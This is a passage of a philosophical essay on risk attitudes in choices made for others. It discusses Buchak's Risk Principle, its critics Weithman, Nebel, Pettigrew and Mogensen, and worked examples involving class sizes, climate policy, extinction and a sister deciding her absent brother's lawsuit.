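Weithman (2025), in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, accepts most of Buchak's premises for the sake of argument and attacks the second. He considers only Rawls's question of how a society's basic institutions should distribute primary goods. If each party has an equal chance of being each person, her chance of belonging to a social class is that class's share of the population, so she must know which classes would exist under each principle on the list and how large they would be.

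The sizes of the classes can change the result. Suppose a principle leads to a lower class with a utility of 2, a middle class with 5 and an upper class with 9. If 60 percent of people are in the upper class and 20 percent in each of the others, the arrangement is worth 5.36 with an importance function of p². If 60 percent are in the lower class instead, with 20 percent in each of the others, it is worth only 2.64. A rival principle that gave everyone 4 would be worse than the first arrangement and better than the second. A party who used maximin would prefer the rival in both cases, without needing to know the size of any class.

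Weithman doubts that the parties could know the sizes of the classes. To predict them under average utility, the parties would have to know what wages would attract enough people to become firefighters, doctors and teachers. Those wages depend on how much each person values leisure and how satisfied people are with their pay once they see what others earn. Labour markets are also imperfect, and nobody can count on them to settle where average utility is highest.

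Buchak (2023) had already considered this kind of objection in *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments*, which asks us to imagine a law of human behaviour that would let us work out the size of each class under any arrangement. She sees only two ways this information could be morally irrelevant. It might lead a party to favour herself or people like her, in which case the veil should hide it, or it might make no difference to a good decision. Knowing the size of a class doesn't tell a party which class she belongs to, so it cannot bias her. Buchak concludes that the parties should have the information, and that if it is irrelevant, its irrelevance should follow from their decision rule.

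Weithman replies that the veil is meant to do more than make the parties impartial. Any law about class sizes would depend on a society's technology, natural resources, public services and culture. Parties who relied on it would be choosing principles for one kind of society, and might choose differently for another. They would also have to take its present features for granted, including any unfair advantage that employers have over workers. Principles that depend on such features cannot be used to criticise them, but Weithman thinks the most basic principles of justice are for criticising such features.

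The reply is persuasive about basic principles, but it also raises a problem for Rawls. His parties have to judge how well the worst-off people would live under each principle, and this too depends on technology, resources and how markets work. Maximin therefore requires some information, though much less than Buchak's rule. Weithman could say that Rawls's parties need only general facts, but they may need quite detailed ones to tell whether the guaranteed minimum is good enough.

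Weithman does not deny that Buchak's approach may suit narrower questions where facts about a particular society are clearly relevant, such as how to allocate scarce medical resources or share the costs of climate policy. His objection also does not count against the Risk Principle itself. The helper with the ice pack has the only probabilities she needs, those of a muscle spasm and a pulled muscle.

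## Choosing for many people with different attitudes to risk

A helper who knows how her acquaintance feels about risk can choose as he would. If her choice affects two people with different attitudes to risk, sometimes both would still choose the same option. But in 2020 the philosopher Simon Blessenohl showed that an option everyone prefers beforehand can be certain to turn out worse than another, even though it would seem odd to choose against everyone's preference.

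### Ann and Bob

Suppose Ann is cautious, with a risk function of p², and Bob is bold, with a risk function of √p. The helper must choose one of two options for them, and the two states are equally likely.

| | State 1 | State 2 | Value to Ann | Value to Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | Ann 4, Bob 10 | Ann 4, Bob 0 | 4 | 7.07 |
| Option B | Ann 11, Bob 5 | Ann 1, Bob 5 | 3.5 | 5 |

Ann would get 4 for certain under A and values B at 1 + ¼ × 10 = 3.5, so she prefers A. Bob values his gamble under A at about 0.707 × 10 = 7.07, more than the 5 he would get for certain under B, so he prefers A too.

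Yet B leads to a better distribution in both states. In state 1, the worse-off person has 4 under A and 5 under B, and the better-off person has 10 under A and 11 under B. In state 2, the worse-off person has 0 under A and 1 under B, and the better-off person has 4 under A and 5 under B. So in either state, B raises both positions by 1 and leaves the gap between them unchanged. A utilitarian, an egalitarian and a follower of the difference principle would all prefer B's result, and the helper knows this before she chooses.

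Both people prefer A because it gives Ann the sure thing she likes and Bob the gamble he likes, while B gives Ann the gamble and Bob the sure thing. Before the outcome is known, this matters more to them than total utility being 2 units lower under A in each state.

Three principles conflict here:

1. Ex ante Pareto: if everyone affected prefers one option beforehand, each by his or her own reasonable attitude to risk and all with the same probabilities, we should choose it.
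2. Statewise dominance: if one option has a better outcome than another in every state that might occur, we should choose it.
3. Anonymity: the value of a distribution depends only on how many people have each level of utility, and it rises if every level rises.

Ex ante Pareto requires A. By anonymity, B has the better outcome in both states, so statewise dominance requires B.

One way to defend A is to compare the complaints Ann and Bob could make afterwards. If the helper chooses A and state 2 comes about, Bob gets 0 when he could have had 5, but he wanted the gamble. If she chooses B and state 2 comes about, Ann gets 1 when she could have had 4, and she never wanted the gamble. Her complaint seems much stronger than Bob's. *Risk Attitudes and Justifiability to Each* (2022) also bases an answer to Blessenohl on complaints. The weakness of this defence is that the helper's choice depends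 on her not knowing the state. If she could look first, and cared only about the distribution, she would choose B whatever she saw.

Another option is to let people's attitudes to risk affect how we compare final distributions. In *A new puzzle in the social evaluation of risk*, Zuber and Fleurbaey (2022) prove that no method of evaluation can be rational, respect individual preferences and also ignore attitudes to risk when an outcome involves no risk. Someone who gave up the last requirement could say that Bob's boldness matters even in state 2, where he has lost. But utility already measures how good an outcome is for Bob, and it is hard to see why having nothing should be less bad for him because he likes to gamble.

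Richard Pettigrew thinks that overruling everyone is less shocking than it sounds. *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* (Mogensen 2024) reports his argument that people who maximise expected utility can also agree on the wrong option if they disagree about probabilities. Suppose one policy gives two people 6 each. Another gives the first person 10 in state 1 and nothing in state 2, and the second person the reverse. If each is 90 percent confident that the state that favours her will occur, both value the gamble at 9 and prefer it, although one of them is certain to get nothing. A government could reasonably ignore this agreement. But these two people cannot both be right about the odds, whereas Ann and Bob agree on the odds and neither has made a mistake, so overruling Ann and Bob needs a better justification.

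### Nebel's argument against Buchak

The conflict might seem to arise because Ann and Bob have different attitudes to risk. If everyone had the same attitude, and society gave the same priority to worse-off people as each person gave to worse outcomes, we might expect the conflict to disappear.

A society's ranking of policies can conflict with the preferences of everyone affected. *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance* (Nebel 2020) describes one policy that gives two people 3 each and another that gives one of them 8 and the other nothing, with each equally likely to get the 8. A society with Buchak's importance function set at p² values the first policy at 3 and the second at 2, whoever gets the 8, so it prefers the first. Two people who maximise expected utility prefer the second, because the gamble is worth 4 to each of them. But if they too have a risk function of p²,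 they value the gamble at 2 and agree with society.

Nebel then shows that the agreement does not hold in other cases. In his examples, the two states are equally likely, and Cat and Dan share a cautious attitude to risk that gives the same values as p². Each cell lists Cat's utility, then Dan's.

| Option | State 1 | State 2 | Value to Cat | Value to Dan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 32, 32 | 56, 24 | 38 | 26 |
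| D | 32, 28 | 60, 32 | 39 | 29 |
| E | 24, 32 | 56, 32 | 32 | 32 |
| F | 52, 24 | 24, 52 | 31 | 31 |

A society that follows Buchak's view of distribution could evaluate these options in three ways. The ex post method is to calculate the value of the distribution in each state, then apply the risk function to those values. The ex ante method is to calculate the value of each person's prospect, then apply the importance function to those values. The veiled method is to imagine one person who has an equal chance of being Cat or Dan in either state, and treat the four possible results as a single gamble.

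| Option | Ex post | Ex ante | Veiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 32 | 29 | 30 |
| D | 31.5 | 31.5 | 32 |
| E | 29 | 32 | 30 |
| F | 31 | 31 | 31 |

The ex post method ranks C above D, although Cat and Dan would both prefer D whatever their attitude to risk. D gives each of them at least as good a chance of reaching any given level of utility, and a better chance of reaching some. D ranks lower only because the value of the whole distribution varies, which is a risk that neither person faces. That value is 29 in state 1 and 39 in state 2 under D, but 32 in both states under C.

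The ex ante method ranks E above D, although D has the better distribution in both states. In state 1, D gives the two people 28 and 32, while E gives them 24 and 32. In state 2, D gives them 32 and 60, while E gives them 32 and 56. Nebel adds that a society using this method would refuse free information. If it could learn which state was actual by looking under a napkin, it would choose D after looking, so it must avoid looking in order to choose E. It would refuse to look even if looking gave everyone a very small benefit.

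The veiled method breaks both principles. It ranks F above E, although Cat and Dan both prefer E. It also ranks F above C, although by Buchak's own measure C's distribution is worth 32 in each state and F's only 31. Nebel thinks Buchak's appeal to the veil of ignorance leads to this method. A party behind the veil doesn't know which state is actual or who she is, and has no reason to deal with one kind of ignorance before the other.

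Buchak would find it hard to give up ex ante Pareto. She says that only the interests of individuals matter, and she defends cautious choices as ones we could justify to each person. An option that everyone likes less is difficult to justify to anyone. An egalitarian who thinks that inequality is bad in itself has more room to reject the principle, and can say that equality is sometimes worth a worse prospect for everyone. Buchak would find it at least as hard to give up statewise dominance, which her theory requires of each person's own choices.

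Nebel claims only to have weakened the argument that connects Buchak's theory of individual choice to her view of distribution, not to have refuted either one. Buchak could reply that her parties compare distributions whose results are already known, and that society needs some other rule for uncertain policies. But a more general version of the problem limits what that rule could be.

Mogensen gives an example using the Allais gambles. Afryea and Beom-seok both have a risk function of p², so each prefers gamble 4 to gamble 3 and gamble 1 to gamble 2. Both therefore prefer an option that gives Afryea gamble 4 and Beom-seok gamble 1 to an option that gives Afryea gamble 3 and Beom-seok gamble 2.

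| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First option: Afryea | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| First option: Beom-seok | $0 | $5 million | $0 |
| Second option: Afryea | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| Second option: Beom-seok | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |

Whichever ticket is drawn, both options give out the same two prizes, though they may differ in who gets which. If we added a dollar to every prize in the second option, it would be better whichever ticket was drawn, yet both people would still prefer the first. Nebel proves that this kind of conflict can arise whenever people reject the sure-thing principle, even if they all reject it in the same way.

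### Whose attitude should a group use?

A group could avoid comparing different attitudes by adopting one risk function for everybody. Under a common function r, option A is worth 4 to Ann and 10 × r(½) to Bob, while B is worth 1 + 10 × r(½) to Ann and 5 to Bob, so B's total is 2 higher whatever r is. The helper can then choose B on the basis of totals, but only by disregarding at least one person's own attitude to risk. She also still has to decide which common attitude to use when a safe option competes with a risky one.

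In *What we together risk* (2021), Pettigrew recalls climbing Sgùrr na Banachdich, a mountain on the Isle of Skye, with his friend Alex. Halfway up, mist and heavy rain came in. They agreed on how good and how likely each outcome was, but Pettigrew wanted to turn back and Alex wanted to go on. They talked about it and turned back. Pettigrew asks what Alex should have done if Alex had been leading on the rope and had to decide for both of them. He thinks Alex should have turned back, and that he should have done the same for Alex if their attitudes had been reversed.

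This suggests that the more cautious person's attitude should decide. Pettigrew mentions that Ittay Nissan-Rozen and Jonathan Fiat defend a version of this rule that also covers people who value the outcomes differently. But he rejects the rule in its simple form because of another choice he faced, between a safe job in Bristol and a less predictable one in Paris. He preferred Bristol, and his partner, who would move with him, preferred Paris. Pettigrew thinks either city would have been permissible if his partner had been forced to decide alone.

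The difference seems to be that a climber could get badly hurt, while Paris could only be less enjoyable than Bristol. Pettigrew therefore considers a rule on which the more cautious person decides only when an option could cause harm. His reason is that we need people's consent before exposing them to a risk of harm. Harm must then mean falling below some fixed level of well-being, since otherwise a disappointing year in Paris would count as harm too.

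Pettigrew's last example is a community of five million people who must decide whether to replace coal-fired power stations with nuclear ones. They all agree on the chance of an accident and how bad it would be. Four and a half million want the nuclear stations, and half a million, who are more cautious, do not. If the most cautious person decided, the community would have to keep burning coal. Pettigrew thinks it may build the nuclear stations, so he gives up the rule for large groups. He ends without a theory, because he also gives up his explanation after finding no other case in which someone's refusal of consent blocks an action until enough other people are in favour.

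Averaging people's attitudes to risk avoids giving anyone a veto. Mogensen reports that Pettigrew later proposed this for decisions that might harm members of a group, with more weight given to the more cautious members. Suppose a safe option is worth 95, while a risky one has a 97 percent chance of being worth 100 and is otherwise worth 0. A risk-neutral person values the risky option at 97 and takes it, while someone with a risk function of p² values it at about 94 and refuses it. The average favours the safe option only if the cautious members have more than about 69 percent of the total weight.

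If everyone counts equally, two climbers with these attitudes go on, contrary to Pettigrew's judgement. If a cautious person counts three times as much as a neutral one, the cautious climber has 75 percent of the weight, so the pair turn back. In the community, only one citizen in ten is cautious, so the cautious citizens have 25 percent of the weight and the community builds the nuclear stations. A weighted average can therefore fit Pettigrew's reactions to both cases. But those reactions are the only support for the figure of three, and the rule doesn't explain why caution should count for more when someone could get hurt.

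A group could also use a fixed attitude to risk that doesn't depend on its members' attitudes. Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, mentions two such views without endorsing either: that groups should always use the most cautious reasonable attitude, and that they should always maximise expected utility. Maximising expected utility has one great advantage. If everyone agrees on the probabilities and society adds up utilities, the sum of people's expected utilities always equals the expected sum of their utilities, so an option that is better for everyone beforehand can't be worse in every state. But this view ignores Ann's caution and Bob's boldness. The cautious view ignores them too, lacks that advantage, and would stop the community from building nuclear stations even if all five million people wanted them.

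### Climate policy

Unlike Ann and Bob, future people can't tell us how they feel about risk, and many of our choices affect them more than anyone now alive. Buchak argues that climate policy should therefore be very cautious. In a deliberately simple model, an "industrious" policy allows unlimited carbon emissions and a "precautionary" policy restricts them. The table gives Buchak's illustrative utilities for drastic warming of six degrees and for no noticeable warming.

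| Policy | Chance of drastic warming | If it happens: present people | If it happens: future people | If it does not: everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrious | 5% | −1,000 | −10,000 | 500 |
| Precautionary | 1% | −1,000 | −10,000 | 0 |

Future people's preference depends on their attitude to risk.

| Risk function | Industrious policy | Precautionary policy |
|---|---|---|
| r(p) = p | −25 | −100 |
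| r(p) = p² | −524 | −199 |
| r(p) = p^2.5 | −764 | −248 |
| Maximin | −10,000 | −10,000 |

A risk-neutral future person prefers the industrious policy, but even slight caution, such as r(p) = p^1.2, reverses the preference. Maximin does not favor either policy, because drastic warming is possible under both. Buchak also thinks maximin is outside the range of reasonable attitudes to risk. Someone with r(p) = p^2.5 gives the worse half of the outcomes nearly five times as much weight as the better half. Buchak guesses that five times is close to the limit of reasonable caution, though she calls this figure very speculative.

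Under the Risk Principle, the chooser should assume that future people are as cautious as they reasonably could be, and should therefore prefer the precautionary policy. One objection is that groups often let a few members decide for the rest, as when voters elect a government or a polling company questions a sample. If most people alive today would accept the industrious policy in future people's position, perhaps we should assume that future people would too. Buchak replies that future people have not authorised us to decide for them, and that we have no good evidence that their attitudes resemble ours.

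Present people, who would suffer much less from drastic warming, may still prefer the industrious policy for themselves. Buchak argues that when one group is at least as large as another and has more at stake, its preferences should count for at least as much. Since future people meet both conditions, she concludes that climate policy should be very cautious overall. She doesn't claim that the most cautious group must always get its way.

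With her numbers, this step depends on how cautious future people are. If they have r(p) = p^2.5, the industrious policy is about 516 worse for each of them. It is 435 better for each risk-neutral present person, so if we add up these differences, the precautionary policy wins even if the two groups are the same size. If future people have r(p) = p^2, each of them loses only about 325, and the precautionary policy wins only if they outnumber present people by more than about a third. They probably do, but the example shows that the Risk Principle alone does not determine which policy to choose.

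Buchak offers her view as an improvement on the Precautionary Principle, which in its strong form requires precautions whenever we cannot rule out serious environmental harm. Critics say that this principle is vague about what counts as serious harm and leaves out the cost of precautions. On Buchak's view, costs matter, but less than they would to a risk-neutral chooser. A risk-neutral chooser who considered only future people would allow unlimited emissions if a future without warming were worth more than about 421 under that policy. For a risk-averse chooser with r(p) = p^2.5, that future would have to be worth more than about 1,086. Buchak leaves open what a group should do when its members disagree about the probabilities, or when a policy might bring great benefits to bold people now and terrible harm to others later.

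### Human extinction

Pettigrew argues that the same reasoning can count against preventing human extinction. The argument, as Mogensen summarises it, is aimed at total utilitarians, who want to maximise total well-being. They usually conclude that we should try hard to prevent extinction, because the future could contain an enormous number of happy people. But it could also contain enormous suffering, so humanity's survival is a gamble. If we must be very cautious on behalf of future people, we may have to turn the gamble down.

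Suppose, for example, that a good future would be exactly as good as a bad one would be bad, and that extinction has a value of 0. A risk-neutral chooser prefers survival if the chance of a good future is above 50 percent. For a risk-averse chooser with r(p) = p^2.5, the chance must be above about 76 percent, so one who puts it at 70 percent should prefer extinction. Pettigrew's own model implies that a total utilitarian should support efforts to bring about voluntary extinction. He thinks this casts doubt on the method of combining a theory of value with a theory of choice and accepting whatever follows, and he does not take it as a reason to pursue extinction.

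Mogensen replies that Pettigrew applies the cautious attitude at the wrong point. The clearest example is in an earlier version of the paper, Mogensen (2022). Afryea and Beom-seok each have 5 now, and both have a risk function of p². A coin flip would give one of them 11 and the other nothing.

| | Heads | Tails | Value to each person |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flip | 5 and 5 | 5 and 5 | 5 |
| Flip | Afryea 11, Beom-seok 0 | Afryea 0, Beom-seok 11 | 2.75 |

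If we first add up utilities across people, the total is 10 without the flip and 11 with it, whichever way the coin lands. Since both totals are certain, the risk function has no effect, and we flip the coin. If we first work out what each person's prospect is worth and then add those values, flipping is worth 5.5 and not flipping is worth 10, so we don't flip.

Only the second procedure follows what Afryea and Beom-seok want. Mogensen therefore thinks that respect for people's attitudes to risk requires us to evaluate each person's prospect before adding the results together. Pettigrew's argument about extinction adds up humanity's well-being first and then applies a cautious risk function to the total. A total utilitarian cannot simply switch procedures, since she would then refuse the coin flip even though it is certain to increase total well-being.

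Pettigrew answered in 2023 that we owe other people a justification for our choice of risk function, but not for the choice we then make with it. On his view, a utilitarian is committed to pursuing the greatest total utility, but not to any particular degree of caution in pursuing it. Since several attitudes to risk are reasonable, she should choose among them by consulting the attitudes of the people affected.

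Mogensen finds this unconvincing. If only good outcomes matter, a utilitarian has no reason to favour other people's attitude to risk over any other reasonable one. Any reason to consult them must come from respect for them, and it is hard to see how she respects them by choosing what they all like less. In the coin example, Afryea would prefer the flip under any risk function, so it would hardly reassure her to hear that the chooser had used hers. Mogensen's objection seems right, so Pettigrew's conclusion needs some other ground for caution about the total. A utilitarian could still be cautious about humanity's future because she herself dislikes risk, but she could not claim to do so out of respect for future people.

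### People who may never exist

Evaluating each person's prospect first has its own problem when some of those people might never exist. To work out what a gamble is worth to someone, we need to know how well off she would be in every state. Mogensen holds that she has no level of well-being in states where she never exists. The value of the gamble to her is therefore undefined. Almost any policy with effects over centuries changes who will exist, so the problem arises for most of the people such a policy affects.

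Some philosophers give a person a well-being of zero in states where she doesn't exist, which would solve the problem. Mogensen finds it incredible that someone who doesn't exist could have a level of well-being, just as logic has no temperature. We could instead count only those who will exist whatever happens and treat effects on everyone else as a separate, impersonal part of morality. Mogensen thinks this reasonable, but respect for attitudes to risk would then have little bearing on the distant future.

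A third approach is to evaluate each person's prospect assuming that a particular population exists, add up the values within that population, and then apply the risk function to the different populations. An example that Mogensen credits to Timothy Luke Williamson shows the problem with this approach. There are three equally likely states, and everyone has a risk function of p². A dash means that the person never exists.

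| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afryea | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| Beom-seok | – | 0 | 10 |
| Csaba under gamble G | 0 | 0 | – |
| Csaba under gamble H | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The gambles differ only in state 3, where Csaba has a life worth living under H and never exists under G. It would be strange to prefer G for this reason. Under G, each state contains a different population, with totals of 4, 10 and 10, so the gamble is worth 4 + (2/3)² × 6 = 6.67. Under H, states 2 and 3 contain the same three people, so the method considers those states together. Afryea and Beom-seok then each face an even chance of 10 or nothing, worth 2.5, and Csaba faces an even chance of 1 or nothing, worth 0.25. Their total is 5.25, so H is worth only 4 + (2/3)² × 1.25 = 4.56. Adding a good life makes the gamble look much worse because the method now counts Afryea's and Beom-seok's uncertainty about their own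 shares, which it ignores under G.

Mogensen knows of no rule that respects people's attitudes to risk when the population is fixed and also gives acceptable results when it varies. This doesn't prove that no such rule exists, but it is a serious difficulty for Buchak's climate argument and Pettigrew's. Emissions policy affects where people live and when they have children, and therefore who is born. Today's children will exist whichever policy is chosen, so a government can be cautious on their behalf for Buchak's reason. For people born a century from now, it can still give great weight to avoiding six degrees of warming, because that would be terrible for whoever lived through it. But it would then be acting on a view about how bad that future would be, or how cautious a government ought to be, rather than on what any particular person would have been willing to risk.

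## How to tell the two grounds apart, and where they merge

A government may restrict carbon emissions because it respects what future people would be willing to risk or because it is itself cautious, and the policy looks the same either way. In *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, Buchak describes a smaller case of this kind, in which a donor can have good reason to divide her money among several charities, instead of giving it all to the most promising one, either because she avoids risk or because she dislikes ambiguity.

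Suppose a full donation does 10 units of good if a charity succeeds and none if it fails, while half a donation does 5. If two charities each have an independent one-half chance of success, a donor with a risk function of p² values splitting her money at about 3.1 and giving it all to one charity at 2.5. Suppose instead that exactly one of the two will succeed and nobody knows which. A donor who is neutral about risk but follows Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule values splitting at 5 and giving to one charity at 0. Both donors split their money, so to find out why each does, we have to change the situation and see whether they still split it.

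### Four changes to one decision

Tom has a legal claim but can't be reached, so his sister Ruth, who has power of attorney, must decide tonight whether to settle or go to court. For Tom, settling has a utility of 3.5, winning in court 10, and losing 0. With a one-half chance of winning, the trial is worth 5 to him if he is neutral about risk and 2.5 if his risk function is p².

Ruth might know that the odds are even and that Tom is neutral about risk, but settle out of her own caution because she cannot bear the thought of losing his case. Or she might settle because she knows the odds but has no idea how Tom feels about risk. Or she might settle because she knows that Tom is neutral about risk but doesn't know the odds, since no court has ever heard a case like his and no lawyer will give her a figure.

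The table shows whether each of four changes should send the case to court.

| Change | Ruth's own caution | Tom's unknown attitude | Missing probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bolder person decides for Tom | Yes | No | No, if the reason is lack of evidence |
| Ruth learns that Tom is neutral about risk | No | Yes | No |
| Tom consents to a trial | Not by itself | Yes | Not by itself |
| Lawyers establish a one-half chance of winning | No | No | Yes |

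If only Ruth's own caution kept her from going to court, a bolder brother who took over from her would go. But if he followed the Risk Principle and knew as little about Tom as she does, he would have to settle. We must judge his boldness by what he does with his own money, because his choices for other people may already follow a moral rule. Mogensen likewise reads Buchak as meaning that a person's own attitude to risk is the one that person would use if no such rule applied.

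Replacing Ruth also helps tell the two grounds apart when nobody knows the odds. If she settles because she dislikes unknown odds, a brother who doesn't mind them might go to court, but if she settles because she thinks the evidence supports no estimate, her reason applies to him too, since he has the same evidence. Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, argues that a rational person facing ambiguity should aim for robustness rather than try to avoid ambiguity. The settlement is robust in a simple sense, since Tom gets 3.5 whatever the chance of winning, and this gives anyone in Ruth's position a reason to settle, whatever their tastes.

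If Ruth still settles after learning that Tom is neutral about risk, she wasn't settling only because she didn't know his attitude. Mogensen compares this to paternalism, since she acts for Tom's sake without treating his will as authoritative. An ordinary paternalist at least believes that she knows better, but Ruth may admit that Tom's attitude is as reasonable as her own. Mogensen thinks this makes it even harder to justify replacing his attitude with hers.

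Consent and knowledge usually go together, but Ruth can have one without the other. She may know from years of card games that Tom is bold, without ever having asked him about the claim. Or Tom may be cautious but tell her to go to court because he wants a judge to hear him. Buchak's wording is ambiguous about whether consent is needed. She writes at one point that the person must desire the gamble, and at another that we may not move utility between his possible states without his choosing it. If Tom must choose the gamble himself, what Ruth learned from the card games is not enough.

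A message telling Ruth to do whatever she thinks best would not reveal Tom's attitude to risk, but it would let her use her own, so her caution would become a good reason to settle. If the message clearly instructed her to go to court, she would have a strong reason to comply despite her caution and the unknown odds. The decision would then be largely Tom's, and he can take a chance on unknown odds if he likes.

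Giving Ruth probabilities helps to identify her reason for settling only if she had none before. Suppose the lawyers first put the chance of winning at one half and then raise it to four fifths. The trial is now worth 6.4 even to someone with a risk function of p², so Ruth may well go to court whatever her reason was. Her choice measures how strong her caution is but doesn't identify its source. The new figure must also favour the trial. If the lawyers had given no estimate before and now put the chance at one fifth, the trial would be worth only 2 to a risk-neutral Tom, and Ruth would still settle, but now because the odds were bad.

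Asking what would change if we learned the exact odds also helps to sort arguments about public policy. In *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments*, Buchak separates two reasons for concentrating on the worst case. One is that we lack precise probabilities and should decide as if they were unfavourable. The other is that worse outcomes deserve more weight even when we have precise probabilities. She argues that the second reason is a better foundation for both the difference principle and the Precautionary Principle. A supporter of strict emissions limits who would keep them after learning the exact odds must be relying on something other than the lack of precise probabilities.

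Ruth may have had a reason for her decision even if removing that reason wouldn't change it. Suppose she is cautious herself and also doesn't know Tom's attitude. A bolder brother in her place would still settle, because he wouldn't know Tom's attitude either. Ruth would still settle if she learned that Tom was neutral, because she would still be cautious. Only a bolder brother who also knew that Tom was neutral would go to court. Finding Ruth's reasons therefore requires testing the changes in combination.

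### Ignorance does not favour caution by itself

Suppose that Ruth knows the odds are even and thinks three risk functions equally likely for Tom.

| Tom's risk function | Value of the trial | Value of the settlement |
|---|---|---|
| r(p) = p | 5 | 3.5 |
| r(p) = p^1.5 | 3.54 | 3.5 |
| r(p) = p² | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| **Average** | **3.68** | **3.5** |

Ruth goes to court if she averages over the attitudes Tom might have, but she settles under the Risk Principle, because someone with the most cautious of the three attitudes would settle. She is equally ignorant in both cases, so her ignorance alone cannot explain why she should settle.

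The figures for the trial are all on one scale, because a certain outcome has the same value under every risk function. Each figure is the certain utility that Tom would consider exactly as good as the trial if he had that attitude to risk. This answers the objection that we cannot average across attitudes to risk. A stronger objection is that an attitude to risk does not determine how good a gamble is for a person. If so, neither the average nor the lowest figure measures anything Ruth should care about.

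When Ruth follows the Risk Principle, she judges each option by the least favourable of Tom's possible attitudes and chooses the one that does best. This is maximin again, with Tom's possible attitudes in place of possible states of the world. Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule has the same structure, with possible probabilities instead of attitudes. If Ruth knew only that Tom was neutral and that his chance of winning was at least one quarter, their rule would also value the trial at 2.5.

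*Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* describes maximin as a tempting rule for people who can list the bad outcomes but cannot say how likely they are, though it expresses reservations about using it. People who don't know each other's attitudes face a similar temptation, and giving in to it needs a similar defence. Buchak particularly needs one, because she thinks maximin is an unreasonable attitude to outcomes.

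Under this rule, as under other forms of maximin, it doesn't matter how common each attitude is. Buchak speaks of a sizable minority who would refuse a risk, but the formal principle applies to a minority of any size. If one reasonable person in ten thousand would settle, Ruth must settle unless she knows that Tom is not that person.

Ruth could be cautious about Tom's attitude in a less extreme way by treating it as a further gamble and applying a risk function of p² to that gamble too. With the three attitudes in the table, the trial is then worth about 3.12, so she still settles, but she now takes account of how common each attitude is. Suppose that everyone is either neutral or has a risk function of p².

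| Ruth's method | Go to court if the share of neutral people is above |
|---|---|
| Average over attitudes | 40 percent |
| Apply p² to the uncertainty about attitudes | 63 percent |
| Risk Principle | never, unless everyone is neutral |

Applying p² twice seems a more sensible way to be cautious than giving the most cautious person a veto. But Ruth still needs a reason to use p² instead of averaging, and not knowing Tom's attitude isn't one, since someone who averages may not know it either.

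Buchak mentions two other possible defaults for the parties behind the veil, the median attitude in their society and the typical one. Because people tend to give extra weight to unlikely outcomes that are very good or very bad, she expects either default to favour the very best off as well as the very worst off. *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* reports Tobey Scharding's proposal that a public risk is justifiable if someone with the population's average attitude would accept it. In the example, the median attitude is p^1.5, which narrowly favours the trial.

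### The bold person's complaint

Buchak defends the cautious default by arguing that we can justify it to the most cautious reasonable person, and so to anyone. This assumes that the complaints to worry about come from people who wanted less risk. But Tom may come home, find that Ruth has settled, and complain that she threw away a good chance.

Tom's complaint about the settlement can be stronger than his complaint about going to court, if we measure each by what the options were worth to him beforehand. If he is risk-neutral, the trial was worth 5 to him, which is 1.5 more than Ruth's settlement. If his risk function is p², the settlement was worth only 1 more to him than the trial. So Ruth should go to court if she wants to keep the largest possible complaint as small as she can. If Tom might also be a risk lover with a risk function of √p, the trial could be worth 7.07 to him, and his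 complaint about the settlement would be 3.57.

The imbalance can be much greater. If winning had a utility of 13.9 instead of 10, the trial would be worth 3.475 to the most cautious Tom, slightly less than the settlement, so the Risk Principle would still require Ruth to settle. Settling would leave Tom 0.025 better off if he is that cautious and 3.45 worse off if he is risk-neutral.

Buchak would instead compare how badly off Tom ends up. He has nothing if he loses in court, but always has 3.5 if Ruth settles. This reply is good if having nothing is terrible, but less convincing if 0 stands for a comfortable life, 3.5 for a slightly better one and 10 for a wonderful one. So much of the defence's strength comes from how bad the worst outcome is, not from Ruth's ignorance of Tom's attitude.

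If Ruth settled, she could tell a bold Tom that she didn't know he would accept the risk of going to court. But she could give a cautious Tom a similar excuse if she went to court and lost, since she didn't know he would refuse the risk. To prefer the first excuse, she has to think that exposing someone to a loss requires permission while withholding a chance does not. That is often plausible when the cautious option leaves a person as he was, but the settlement ends Tom's claim for good.

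If Ruth could instead postpone the hearing until Tom's ship docks, he would have much less to complain about, however bold he is, because he could still have his trial. The case for a cautious default is therefore weaker when the cautious option rules out the risky one. It is weaker still if the settlement would leave Tom without a decent life, because, as Hecht argues, a gamble may then be his only way to get one.

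### Who decides which attitudes are reasonable

Before Ruth can apply the Risk Principle, she has to decide how cautious a reasonable person could be. In Tom's case, she should settle if the most cautious reasonable risk function is p raised to a power above about 1.51, and go to court if the power is lower. If she thinks p² is reasonable, she settles. A bold brother might think that no risk function more cautious than p^1.2 is reasonable. The trial would then be worth at least 4.35 to Tom, and the brother would go to court.

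Neither chooser consults their own attitude directly, and each can sincerely claim to follow the Risk Principle. But people tend to find their own habits reasonable, and a very cautious person probably won't think her own caution falls outside the reasonable range. So replacing the chooser can reverse the decision even when the stated reason is ignorance of Tom's attitude.

The limit also makes a large practical difference. With even odds, a risk-neutral chooser would go to court if winning were worth more than 7. If the limit is p², winning must be worth more than 14. Mogensen reports that Buchak's own rough limit gives a one-half chance a weight of one sixth, so winning would have to be worth more than 21.

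Ruth could guard against her bias by fixing the limit before she knows which option it will favour, or by asking people with different temperaments where they would set it. A survey could measure how cautious people are, but she would still have to decide whether the most cautious of them are reasonable.

### Choosers who share the outcome

Many people who choose for others also choose for themselves. Suppose that Ruth, who had no stake in Tom's claim, now owns it jointly with him, and that each would have a utility of 3.5 from settling, 10 from winning and 0 from losing. Ruth may use her own attitude to risk for her own share, because she bears that risk. For Tom's share she must use the default, which we can take to be p².

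If Ruth is risk-neutral, the trial is 1.5 better for her and 1 worse for Tom, so she goes to court if she adds these differences. If her own risk function is p², the trial is 1 worse for each of them, and she settles. Her caution now properly affects the decision, but she can easily present a wish to protect herself as concern for her brother.

Replacing Ruth with a bolder owner would not show whether she had let her own caution count for too much, because it would also change who bears the risk. A better test would be to give the decision to a solicitor who has no share in the claim, knows Ruth's attitude to risk, and applies it only to her half. If the solicitor goes to court where Ruth would have settled, Ruth was either applying her caution to Tom's half as well or giving her own half too much weight.

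### Unknown attitudes to unknown odds

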